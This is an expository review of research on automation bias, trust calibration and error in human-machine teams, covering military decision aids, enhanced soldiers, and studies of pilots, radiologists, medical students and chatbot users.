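# Human-machine teams and enhanced soldiers: the evidence on operator performance and error

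## What is measured when a person works with an automated aid

Armed forces, airlines and hospitals use *decision aids*, automated systems that inform, warn or recommend while a person makes the decision. People and automated systems that share a task and depend on each other's output form a *human-machine team*. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that militaries mostly use such teams in practice, even with their most autonomous equipment. Research on these teams asks whether people decide better with the aid than without it, and which mistakes they make only because of the aid. Related research studies *enhancement*, meaning a drug, device or procedure intended to raise a healthy soldier's performance or maintain it under fatigue. Both kinds of research apply when an operator judging an aid's advice has taken a stimulant or reads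 the advice on a helmet display.

Suppose an operator in an air-defence unit is watching a radar screen when the identification aid labels an approaching aircraft "hostile". The operator also has the aircraft's height, speed and heading, its transponder reply, a chart of the corridors that friendly aircraft use, a radio, and perhaps a minute to decide. *Trust* is the operator's attitude or belief about how well the aid will perform. *Reliance* is whether the operator accepts, checks or overrides the label. *Calibration* is how well the operator's trust or reliance matches the aid's actual reliability. An operator who accepts every label from an aid that errs one time in three is badly calibrated, and so is one who overrides half the labels from an aid that hardly ever errs.

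An operator who fires on a friendly aircraft because the aid labelled it hostile makes a *commission error*. An operator who misses a real attacker because the aid gave no alert, although the radar picture shows it, makes an *omission error*. Either can result from *automation bias*, which is following an aid's alerts, or its lack of them, instead of checking the other available evidence. *Complacency* is monitoring the system less than its failure rate and the stakes warrant, even when nothing goes wrong. The opposite failing is *algorithm aversion*, the rejection of advice that is likely to be better than one's own judgement, and people are prone to it once they have seen the system err.

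The operator's opportunity to make any of these errors depends on the *level of automation*, which is how much of the task the machine does, from displaying data to acting by itself. To test whether the operator checks the machine's labels, a trainer can insert a *seeded error*, such as a deliberately false "hostile" label, and watch how the operator responds.

### Four outcomes, and the errors they leave out

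Whenever the aid gives advice, the advice is right or wrong and the operator follows or rejects it.

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator follows it | Correct decision | Commission error (over-reliance) |
| Operator rejects it | Good advice lost (under-reliance) | Aid's error caught |

A study that reports only one of these cells can mislead badly. In an invented example, an aid labels 100 aircraft as friendly or hostile and gets 90 right. An operator who accepts every label makes 90 correct decisions and 10 commission errors. A more sceptical operator catches 8 of the 10 wrong labels but overrides 15 of the 90 right ones, making 83 correct decisions. The sceptic shows far less over-reliance but gets fewer aircraft right overall. These totals don't show which operator is better, because they count shooting down a friendly aircraft and letting an attacker through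 as equal errors, which no air-defence unit would do. A test made up only of seeded errors would miss the 15 correct labels that the sceptic overrode.

In some tasks the best policy is to leave the machine alone. Kahn's example is the catapult launch of the F/A-18, a US Navy carrier aircraft, where the flight computer sets the attitude needed to clear the deck and manual correction makes a crash more likely. Under the flight manual, pilots are to stay out of the loop and monitor the launch closely. This is a higher level of automation than a label on a screen, but in both cases, whether heavy reliance is an error depends on how good the system is and what the person could have added.

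Omission errors do not fit in the table because the table starts with the aid's advice, and in these cases the aid gave none. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues let people get used to an aid that worked, then looked at what happened when it first failed, by giving either incorrect advice or none. They link incorrect advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. Other researchers count both as automation bias, so a rate of "automation bias" in one study may include errors that are classified differently in another.

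Omissions are also harder to count. Experimenters know what the operator should have noticed in a simulator because they planted it, but often nobody knows what an operator should have noticed in real operations.

Identification aids for ground troops make it even harder to separate information from advice. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001) describes two systems with which a soldier "interrogates" a possible target by microwave or laser; a returned signal identifies the target as a friend. Neither system can identify a target as hostile. No reply may mean an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose equipment has failed, so a soldier who fires because no reply came back is treating missing information as advice. To study both errors together, over-use and under-use, the researchers ran a laboratory task with an aid that was correct about 90, 75 or 60 per cent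 of the time. Bryant and Smith (2011) later ran two experiments on similar aids for dismounted soldiers at a Canadian defence laboratory.

### Why a trust questionnaire does not measure reliance

Asking people whether they trust an aid is the easiest way to study it, but this measures their attitude. What they do with the aid has to be measured separately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes trust as a broad impression of a system, and reliance as accepting or rejecting its advice case by case. A person can rate a system highly merely because it tends to agree with them.

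Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, took both measurements from the same people. Seventeen US Army aviators completed four five-minute trials on a simulator that made them handle system monitoring, communications, target tracking and resource management at the same time. They could hand any of these tasks to automation, which was 70 per cent reliable in some trials and 90 per cent in others. Before the trials they filled in a questionnaire on their general propensity to trust technology, and after each trial they filled in a checklist on their trust in this automation. The simulator logged when they switched the automation on, whether they had been prompted to do so, and how long they left it running.

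The two questionnaires gave consistent results, but neither predicted use of the automation. Use varied with the situation instead. Aviators handed over tracking and resource management more often than the other two tasks, and they followed prompts more often when they reported a higher workload. They also used the 70 per cent automation about as much as the 90 per cent automation, which looks like poor calibration, though five minutes may be too short to notice the difference.

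With only seventeen people, a simple correlation between two scores has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, so the finding of "no relationship" does not rule out a moderate one. However, other research has also found little or no relationship. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had measured both and found that the correlation across people was on average quite low. Earlier work summarised in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) likewise found that a general propensity to trust does not predict reliance on AI assistance.

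*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a counter-example, in which people who said they relied more on an AI system also agreed with its recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, which accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation between people. But the paper also gives negative correlations within separate explanation conditions (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35), which are hard to reconcile with the pooled figure.

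Agreement is a loose measure of reliance, because the person and the aid can reach the same answer independently. *Adjust for Trust* uses a tighter measure, in which people decide alone, then see the AI's prediction, and the researchers count how often those who disagreed at first switch to it. The air-defence operator would have to record a judgement before the label appears, which is easy in a laboratory but awkward at a live console, where the label and the aircraft appear together.

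If soldiers report high trust in an aid on a survey, a commander cannot tell from their answers how many wrong labels they would catch. It is also unclear how far the older findings apply to newer systems. *Trusted Partners*, a 2021 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, observes that much of the research on trust concerns conventional automation and expert systems, with notably less on autonomous systems or AI.

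### Weak and strong automation bias

Two operators can fire on the same wrong label, one because they never looked at the transponder reply and the other despite seeing that it indicated a friendly aircraft. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) calls the first case weak automation bias and the second strong. An older definition by the human-factors researcher Mary Cummings covers both, describing an operator who "disregards or does not search for contradictory information". The distinction matters for remedies because a prompt to check the transponder might help the first operator, but there is little reason to expect it to help the second much.

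In either case the contrary evidence has to be accessible. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible if a person trained for the role could, with proper effort, recognise that it contradicts the aid. Evidence in a database that would take unreasonably long to find does not qualify. On this account, operators whose commanders give them a few seconds per decision are not showing automation bias, even if they approve everything. Jovchevski and colleagues class such cases as wrongful use of the system.

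In an experiment by Lyell and colleagues (2017), cited as an example of weak bias, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated electronic system. In the simpler scenarios, incorrect advice raised omission errors by 33.3 per cent and commission errors by 65.8 per cent compared with no decision support. One reason given for the commission errors was that the students looked up less of the information that could have shown that the advice was wrong.

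The evidence for strong bias is harder to interpret. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without an AI's help. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the experts dropped their own assessment for a conflicting one from the AI. The change improved the estimate 29 times and made a correct one wrong 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues count those 38, about 7 per cent of the assisted estimates, as strong automation bias. Time pressure did not make such cases more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

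A reviewer of their article objected that the pathologists may simply have been unsure of themselves. It would then be reasonable to defer to a system that has worked well, even though this will sometimes lead to errors. The authors reply that calibration concerns how good the system is, regardless of the user's self-confidence. They give the example of a loan officer who is unsure about an applicant with an irregular income, knows that the AI's data under-represent such people, and still follows its "high risk" label. That officer does seem biased, but only because the officer has a specific reason to doubt the aid in this case. Nothing in the pathology figures shows that the experts had such a reason. Counting only the switches that turned out badly also makes the label of bias depend on luck. Chance could easily produce the gap between 38 harmful switches and 29 helpful ones.

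A trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) gives better evidence that people overrule their own judgement because of where advice comes from. Players judged from a partner's record whether that partner would cooperate. Among those who had judged cooperation very unlikely, 6 per cent cooperated without advice and 44 per cent did so when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. The same advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. It remains unclear how often trained operators overrule their own judgement in this way, and what they are thinking when they do. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found little evidence on whether people who make commission errors give contrary information too little weight or look at it without taking it in. An eye-tracker can show that an operator looked at the transponder reply,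 but not whether the operator took it in or how much weight they gave it.

### Who counts as an enhanced soldier

An enhanced soldier is a healthy soldier who uses a drug, device or procedure to perform better or endure longer. The term excludes treatment that restores an injured soldier to normal function. These drugs, devices and procedures are at widely different stages of development.

Caffeine use is widespread in the military, and the US Air Force has authorised two prescription stimulants, dextroamphetamine and modafinil, to hold off sleepiness in aircrew on long missions. Helmets that project flight and targeting data into the wearer's line of sight are standard equipment for many military pilots. Headsets that lay maps and target markers over an infantry soldier's view have mostly stayed in trials. Units wear body sensors that track heart rate, temperature or sleep during training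 and trials, but using the readings to decide who is fit for a task is still largely experimental.

Exoskeletons, frames worn on the body that take some of the load off the back or legs, have gone through many military trials but have not become standard equipment. Brain stimulation, usually a weak current passed through electrodes on the scalp, is still only a laboratory technique for improving military performance. Patients with paralysis have received brain implants in medical trials, but there is no public record of an army implanting one in a healthy soldier to improve performance.

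Some enhancement devices are also decision aids. A helmet display may show the "hostile" label, and a commander can follow or reject a sensor's warning that a soldier is exhausted. A stimulant, by contrast, changes the operator but not the aid. A study of enhancement that reports only alertness or reaction time therefore omits the relevant measure, which is whether the operator catches more of the aid's errors.

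### Kinds of evidence

More realistic studies tend to have fewer participants. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003) tested soldiers in live-fire scenarios, wearing goggles that dimmed their sight and using an identification aid of varying reliability. This is about as close to the real decision as an experiment can safely get, but it had twelve participants. Accidents provide still more realistic evidence, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, draw on failures in cars, airliners and air defence. But investigators arrive after something has gone wrong, so they learn little about the cases in the other three cells of the table.

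| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Conditions in which people should over-rely or under-rely | Rest on assumptions about behaviour that need separate tests |
| Laboratory experiments | Whether the aid caused a change in errors | Simple tasks with little at stake |
| Simulator studies | What trained operators do in a lifelike task | Few participants, who know that nobody can die |
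| Survey experiments | How choices shift with the advice or its source | Record what people say they would do |
| Field trials | How crews work with real equipment | Few repetitions and often no comparison group |
| Accident investigations | How a real failure unfolded, step by step | No count of the times the same habits did no harm |
| Reports from war | How forces use aids under fire | Secrecy, interested sources and no agreed record of which advice was right |

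## Models that predict when operators will over-rely or under-rely

Most of the theory that researchers apply to military decision aids comes from industrial plants and airliner cockpits. The best-known early statement is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about people who monitor an automated process and must take control when it fails. Its central irony is that the more advanced the control system, the more may depend on the human operator.

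### Why people who only monitor miss failures

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator still does the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also monitor the machine and take over from it when necessary.

Taking over manual control requires skills that fade without use. An experienced plant operator changes the output smoothly with a few actions, while a novice makes it swing around the target. After long enough as a monitor, the expert may perform like a novice, and will probably have to take over when something has already gone wrong. Operators who only monitor also lack up-to-date knowledge of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, which nobody can do when they have to respond to an alarm at once.

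Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge argues that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can detect abnormal readings instead, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators log the readings doesn't keep them attentive, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

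If engineers installed a computer because it weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, even an attentive operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task" if human judgement was inadequate in the first place. The air-defence operator is in a somewhat better position because they can read a transponder reply without the aid, but this advantage shrinks as the aid combines more sources.

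If Bainbridge is right, operators will take over less well the longer a system has run without trouble, so the most successful systems may need the most operator training. The decline would take time to appear, because the first people to monitor a new system still have the skills they learned by doing the job manually.

Bainbridge also describes under-reliance at one automated plant, where operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless management was present. She warns against keeping operators alert by making the computer fail more often, because they would stop trusting it. Trainers who use seeded errors face a similar risk.

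*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a criticism of human-factors engineering prompted by *Ironies of Automation*, argues that the field tends to treat variation in human performance as a liability, although few of its remedies would work without that variation. An operator who is willing to depart from the aid can catch errors but can also create them.

### Competition for attention

An operator in combat may have far too much to do, unlike Bainbridge's monitor, who has too little. The attention model in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* covers this kind of overload. The paper's review of experiments found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention.

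In the model, operators tend to pay less attention to a system when it is reliable and consistent, some more than others. When they are busy with other work, they shift attention from the automated task to the manual ones and lose track of the underlying data. This does no harm while the aid is right, so each uneventful period strengthens the habit, and a failure that the operator notices weakens it. The same shift of attention can produce both omission and commission errors.

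Some reduction in checking is sensible, because rechecking an aid that is right 99 times in 100 takes time away from the radio. The model only describes where attention goes, so it cannot show whether a particular operator was complacent.

The attention model's prediction about workload seems to conflict with an observation by Sinaiko (1972), which Bainbridge quotes. Operators let the computer assign most tasks when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. The aviators studied by Ranes and colleagues did the opposite and were more likely to follow prompts to use automation when their workload was higher. Busy operators might override an aid more often while also checking it less, because they revert to their own habits. To test the attention model, a study has to record both what operators looked at and what they did.

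### How much of the decision the machine makes

The design of the aid also affects how much the operator still has to think. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation into four stages that roughly follow how a person processes information.

| Stage | What the machine does | Air-defence example |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Gathers and sorts data | The radar follows a new contact by itself |
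| Information analysis | Combines data and draws inferences | The display projects the aircraft's path and shows it leaving its corridor |
| Decision selection | Recommends or chooses an action | The aid recommends firing |
| Action implementation | Carries out the action | The launcher fires |

Each stage can have its own level of automation, on a scale that runs from the person doing everything to the machine acting without regard to the person. A system can therefore automate nearly all data gathering and recommend nothing. Around the middle of the scale, the machine suggests one option and acts only if the person approves. A little higher, it acts unless the person vetoes in time. Designers are to compare the options first by their effects on workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, and then by the system's reliability and the consequences of wrong decisions.

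Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends a trade-off model that grew out of this scheme. A higher level or a later stage counts as a higher *degree* of automation, which should improve routine performance and reduce workload but make performance worse when the automation fails. An operator who sees only a projected flight path must still interpret it and may notice the friendly transponder reply while doing so, but a recommendation to fire removes that step.

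The stages are harder to separate in practice than in the table. A "hostile" label is formally an analysis, but it works as a recommendation when the rules require the crew to engage hostile aircraft. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, another critic of the scheme, agree with him that models built on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that predictions differ frustratingly from real-life observations. Wickens claims only that revisions to the trade-off model can address some of Kaber's concerns. The model is probably safer as a source of hypotheses about an identification aid than as a rule for designing a whole command post.

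### Trust that follows the machine's abilities

Two operators with the same console and workload may use an automated aid differently. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) attribute part of the difference to trust, which they think guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand fully and procedures don't cover the situation. In their account, beliefs about the aid shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use it, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an aid but not use it because switching it on takes too long.

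This explains why trust questionnaires often predict reliance poorly. It also makes the account hard to refute, because a weak link between trust and reliance can always be attributed to workload, self-confidence or lack of time. A fair test would have to measure those factors as well.

When trust exceeds what the system can do, Lee and See expect *misuse*, the term that Parasuraman and Riley use for over-reliance. When trust falls short, they expect *disuse*, or rejection of a capable system. Calibration in this sense can be right on average and still fail in particular cases, so Lee and See add two further properties:

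- *Resolution* is how far trust changes when the aid's ability changes. The aviators who used 70 per cent automation about as much as 90 per cent automation may have had poor resolution.
- *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment. An operator with high specificity might trust the labels on airliners but not those on low-flying helicopters, and trust all of them less once jamming starts.

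An operator who lacks both will over-rely on the aid where it is weak and under-rely on it where it is strong.

Trust can rest on the aid's record (*performance*), on how it works (*process*) or on what its designers meant it to do (*purpose*). Lee and See expect trust that rests on only one of these to be volatile. An operator who knows only that the aid has a good record cannot tell whether its first visible error is a local fault or a sign that it is useless. Much of the support for this prediction comes from research on trust between people, including couples and colleagues, so it needs to be tested separately for machines.

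Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment that gives armies reason not to favour sceptics as operators. People who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of failures when its reliability was constant, against 18.7 per cent for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, but present this as a possibility to investigate.

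How operators reach good calibration is less clear. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) still described research on the psychological processes behind calibration as rather scarce. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* applies the same framework to AI agents in time-pressured decisions. Specificity should matter even more there if an agent's ability varies from one request to the next.

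### When a human check improves accuracy

Well-calibrated trust in an aid is not enough for an operator to identify which labels are wrong. Suppose an operator knows that an aid errs one time in twenty and therefore overrides one label in twenty at random. Together they would be right 90.5 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the aid alone.

To see when a check helps, let *a* be the share of the aid's recommendations that are right, *c* the chance that the operator catches a wrong one, and *o* the chance that the operator overrides a right one. Assume that there are only two possible answers, so that rejecting a wrong one always gives the right one. The team is right when the operator accepts right advice, which happens in a(1 − o) of cases, and when the operator catches wrong advice, which happens in (1 − a)c:

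**team accuracy = a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c**

The aid alone is right in a fraction *a* of cases. The team therefore beats it only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *a* × *o*, meaning that the operator corrects more wrong decisions than they introduce.

If an aid is 95 per cent accurate and an operator catches half its errors but also overrides 5 per cent of its correct recommendations, the team is right 92.75 per cent of the time, which is worse than the aid alone. If the operator overrides only 2 per cent, the team reaches 95.6 per cent. The break-even override rate is about 2.6 per cent, and it falls quickly as aids improve.

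| Aid's accuracy | Most right advice the operator can override without lowering accuracy, catching half the errors | The same, catching every error |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 90% | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| 95% | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

The condition can also be written as c/o > a/(1 − a). If the aid is right 95 per cent of the time, the operator must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong label as a right one. General competence is not enough to meet this condition. An operator whose own judgement is right 85 per cent of the time, independently of the aid, and who always follows that judgement will catch 85 per cent of the aid's errors but lower the team's accuracy from 95 to 85 per cent. Such an operator would do better to accept the label by default and override it only on strong evidence about the particular aircraft.

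The formula treats *a* and *c* as independent, but Bainbridge's argument and the attention model both imply that *c* falls as *a* rises. Suppose engineers improve an aid from 95 to 97 per cent accuracy and the operator, now less watchful, catches 10 per cent of its errors instead of 50. Uncaught errors rise slightly, from 2.5 to 2.7 per 100 recommendations. An improvement to 99 per cent with the same loss of vigilance would cut them to 0.9. A better aid can therefore make a team safer even if its remaining errors become harder to catch, but a small improvement may not offset the loss of vigilance.

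### Unequal costs and rare targets

Accuracy gives every error the same weight. If following wrong advice does harm F and rejecting right advice does harm R, the operator's check is worth having when (1 − a)c × F is greater than a × o × R. The operator who overrode 5 per cent of right recommendations lowered the team's accuracy, but that operator's check would still be worth having if following wrong advice did more than 1.9 times as much harm as rejecting right advice.

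Bainbridge reports a study by Ephrath (1980) in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

In air defence, the consequences of a wrong label also depend on which label it is, so a crew needs to know how often each label is right. The aid's overall accuracy can be very misleading about this.

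Suppose 1 contact in 100 is hostile, and the aid labels 95 per cent of hostile contacts and 5 per cent of harmless ones as hostile. Out of 10,000 contacts, it correctly labels 95 of the 100 hostile ones and wrongly labels 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones as hostile. Only 95 of its 590 "hostile" labels, or about 16 per cent, are therefore correct. Of its 9,410 "not hostile" labels, only 5 are wrong.

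This aid is 95 per cent accurate overall, yet an operator who fires on every "hostile" call will be wrong about five times in six. An operator who learns to ignore the calls will be right more often but will let 95 attackers through. A more reasonable policy than either is to treat a "hostile" call as a reason to look harder.

The same arithmetic can distort training. In an exercise where half the contacts are hostile, 95 per cent of this aid's "hostile" calls will be right. A crew could learn to trust the aid appropriately in that exercise, then carry the same level of trust into a patrol where only 16 per cent of those calls are right, even though the aid has not changed.

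### When the operator and the aid share faulty data

A second check is most useful when it uses different evidence. Suppose the crew checks each "hostile" call against another sensor with the same error rates but independent errors. About 90 of the 95 real attackers and 25 of the 495 false alarms would be confirmed, so about 78 per cent of the confirmed calls would be right. If the second sensor repeated the first one's data, every call would be confirmed and the figure would stay at 16 per cent.

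An operator may check the aid's label against an outdated chart of flight corridors that the aid also used. Their agreement can make the operator more confident without adding any new evidence. Reports on the strike at Minab in Iran raise the same problem.

Shared faults reduce *c* in the formula. Suppose that shared data cause 60 per cent of all errors, and that the operator catches none of these but half of the errors that arise inside the aid. The overall catch rate then falls from 50 to 20 per cent. If the operator still overrides only 2 per cent of right advice, the team's accuracy falls from 95.6 to 94.1 per cent, which is below that of the aid alone.

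Telling this operator to be more careful would not help. Under Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, these cases count as automation bias only if contrary evidence was accessible elsewhere. Tests with seeded errors can also miss this weakness. A trainer who falsifies only the label leaves the correct information on the other displays, so the test measures how well operators catch the aid's own mistakes, but not how well they catch mistakes in the underlying data.

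### Predictions that studies can test

Experiments with civilian operators have tested several of these predictions, some of which follow from the models and others from the arithmetic.

1. A more reliable aid leaves its rare errors less often caught, especially when the operator has other tasks.
2. Operators check the aid's evidence less as competing work increases, whether or not they also override it more.
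3. Operators miss the first failure after a long run of correct performance more often than they miss later failures.
4. When two equally reliable aids fail, the one that recommends an action causes more commission errors than the one that only displays or analyses information.
5. People who have only monitored a system take over more slowly and less accurately than people who have been controlling it, and the gap widens with time since their last practice.
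6. Operators who know where an aid is weak override it more selectively than operators who know only its average accuracy.
7. Adding a human check to a highly accurate aid lowers accuracy unless operators override very little right advice.
8. When hostile contacts become rarer and the aid stays the same, a larger share of its "hostile" calls are false, and operators who notice this begin to reject true ones as well.
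9. Operators catch fewer errors that come from data they share with the aid than errors that arise inside the aid, even when they check both with equal care.

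## Studies of civilian operators in flight, medicine and process control

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran two experiments that they describe as the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people completed four half-hour sessions on a desktop flight simulation, tracking a target by hand and managing the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants had to notice any malfunctions the routine missed. The share it caught was constant for some people, either high or low, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

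After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine caught substantially fewer failures than people with the changing one. When monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was.

This fits the attention model, in which people neglect an automated task because other work competes with it. It gives weaker support to the prediction that people catch an aid's errors less often when the aid is more reliable, because some participants had an aid that was consistently poor, and the unchanging routine seems to have been enough to dull their attention. People who only monitored did well, but each session lasted only half an hour, so their results do not refute Bainbridge's claim about watching a quiet display for that long.

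*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the later experiments, found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

To find out how many errors an aid causes, researchers need to know how people perform on the same events without it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports such a comparison. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes what is evidently the same experiment in more detail.

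Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into the red. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. It gave a correct prompt for 88 of the 100 events, no prompt for six and a wrong prompt for six. The experimenters warned these students that the aid was imperfect and told them that the gauges and map were always right.

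| Events | Average correct responses with the aid | Without the aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct prompt | 83.0 | 71.9 | +11.2 |
| 6 with no prompt | 3.6 | 5.8 | −2.3 |
| 6 with a wrong prompt | 2.1 | About 6 (implied by the total) | −3.9 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 | +5.0 |

The aided students missed 41 per cent of the events for which they got no prompt, while the unaided students missed 3 per cent of the same events. The aided students also followed 65 per cent of the wrong prompts, even though instruments they knew to be accurate showed otherwise. Only one of them followed none of the six wrong prompts, and 23 per cent followed all of them.

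In the 1999 study, students with the aid did better over all 100 events than students without it, because the aid's help with ordinary events outweighed the errors it caused. The statement in the paper's abstract that people without the aid outperformed people with it applies to the 12 events on which the aid failed.

The aid alone would have been right 88 times in a hundred, so the students' checking added less than one correct response per hundred. They caught 47 per cent of the aid's failures but responded wrongly to 5.6 per cent of the events it prompted correctly. By the formula for team accuracy, an error rate of 6.4 per cent on those events would have made them no more accurate than the aid alone. Some of these errors were probably missed button presses rather than decisions to override the aid, but they reduced accuracy just as much.

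The students relied too much on the aid and followed its wrong prompts, even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average they thought that about 82 per cent of its prompts were right, when the true figure was 94 per cent. Students who felt that they could leave responsibility for the gauges and map to the aid made more errors of both kinds. A second experiment, with 144 students, produced similar but somewhat lower error rates, with an average of 3.25 commission errors and 1.85 omission errors out of six opportunities each.

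Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" for such errors, especially omissions, because several mechanisms can produce them. They warn that the term encourages managers to choose training or new procedures, which do not address every cause. Skitka's students could have missed unprompted events because they had learned to look at a gauge when a prompt appeared, even if they did not believe the aid caught everything.

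### Professional pilots and a false fire warning

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested pilots who flew aircraft with computerised "glass" cockpits, because students might be easier to mislead than professionals. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials in which professional pilots made a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays that closely resembled those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the crew-alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available.

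Almost all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer. They knew the right policy but did not apply it, so an exam on procedures would not have revealed the problem.

Aviation Today does not give the number of pilots behind "virtually all", or a rate for pilots without the alert. It also describes a separate experiment comparing two kinds of cockpit equipment, in which 25 per cent of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75 per cent of crews whose equipment sensed the state of the aircraft automatically.

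Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots explaining their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A pilot who reports having seen other signs of fire may therefore be sincerely mistaken, which makes it hard to tell weak from strong automation bias in interviews.

Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on their errors. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

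### Doctors with wrong suggestions

A pilot can check a fire warning against another instrument, but a radiologist who doubts a suggestion about a mammogram has to judge the same image again. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast-imaging findings. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

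The table shows their results. Its group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher. Its figures for average experience come from *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), a trade-press report.

| Radiologists | Average experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
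|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists were much more accurate when the suggestion was wrong, but barely more accurate when it was right. If these percentages describe the 40 test cases, the inexperienced radiologists were right about 62 per cent of the time overall and the very experienced ones about 71 per cent. Copying every suggestion from the supposed AI would have scored 70 per cent. Only the most experienced group, which had five members, scored higher than that.

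Dratsch and colleagues compared readings made with right and wrong suggestions, but did not compare either with unaided reading. The drop from about 80 to 20 per cent therefore combines the help that inexperienced radiologists got from right suggestions with the harm that wrong ones did. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were also harder to read, the radiologists would have made more errors on them anyway.

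The experiment on medical students' prescribing avoids this problem because it included prescribing without decision support. According to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors. Neither interruptions nor task complexity affected how often the students made automation-bias errors, which the attention model does not easily explain.

Lyell and Coiera have proposed another explanation, *verification complexity*, which is the difficulty of checking an aid's output. It would distinguish the pilot, who only has to glance at another instrument, from the radiologist, who has to redo the reading. But the false fire warning shows that people can skip even an easy check.

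### Wrong answers from a chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026) tested reliance on chatbots in three experiments, reported in the Wharton School preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Participants solved seven puzzles that tend to prompt a quick wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think of 10.

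In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. About half its answers were wrong. People with access opened the chat on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they followed right answers 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong ones 79.8 per cent.

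People solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles without the chatbot. With access to it, they solved 71.0 per cent when it had the right answer and 31.5 per cent when it had the wrong one, including puzzles on which they never opened the chat. If the chatbot were right half the time, people with access to it would average about 51 per cent. This is slightly better than their results without it, because they got more than half the puzzles wrong on their own.

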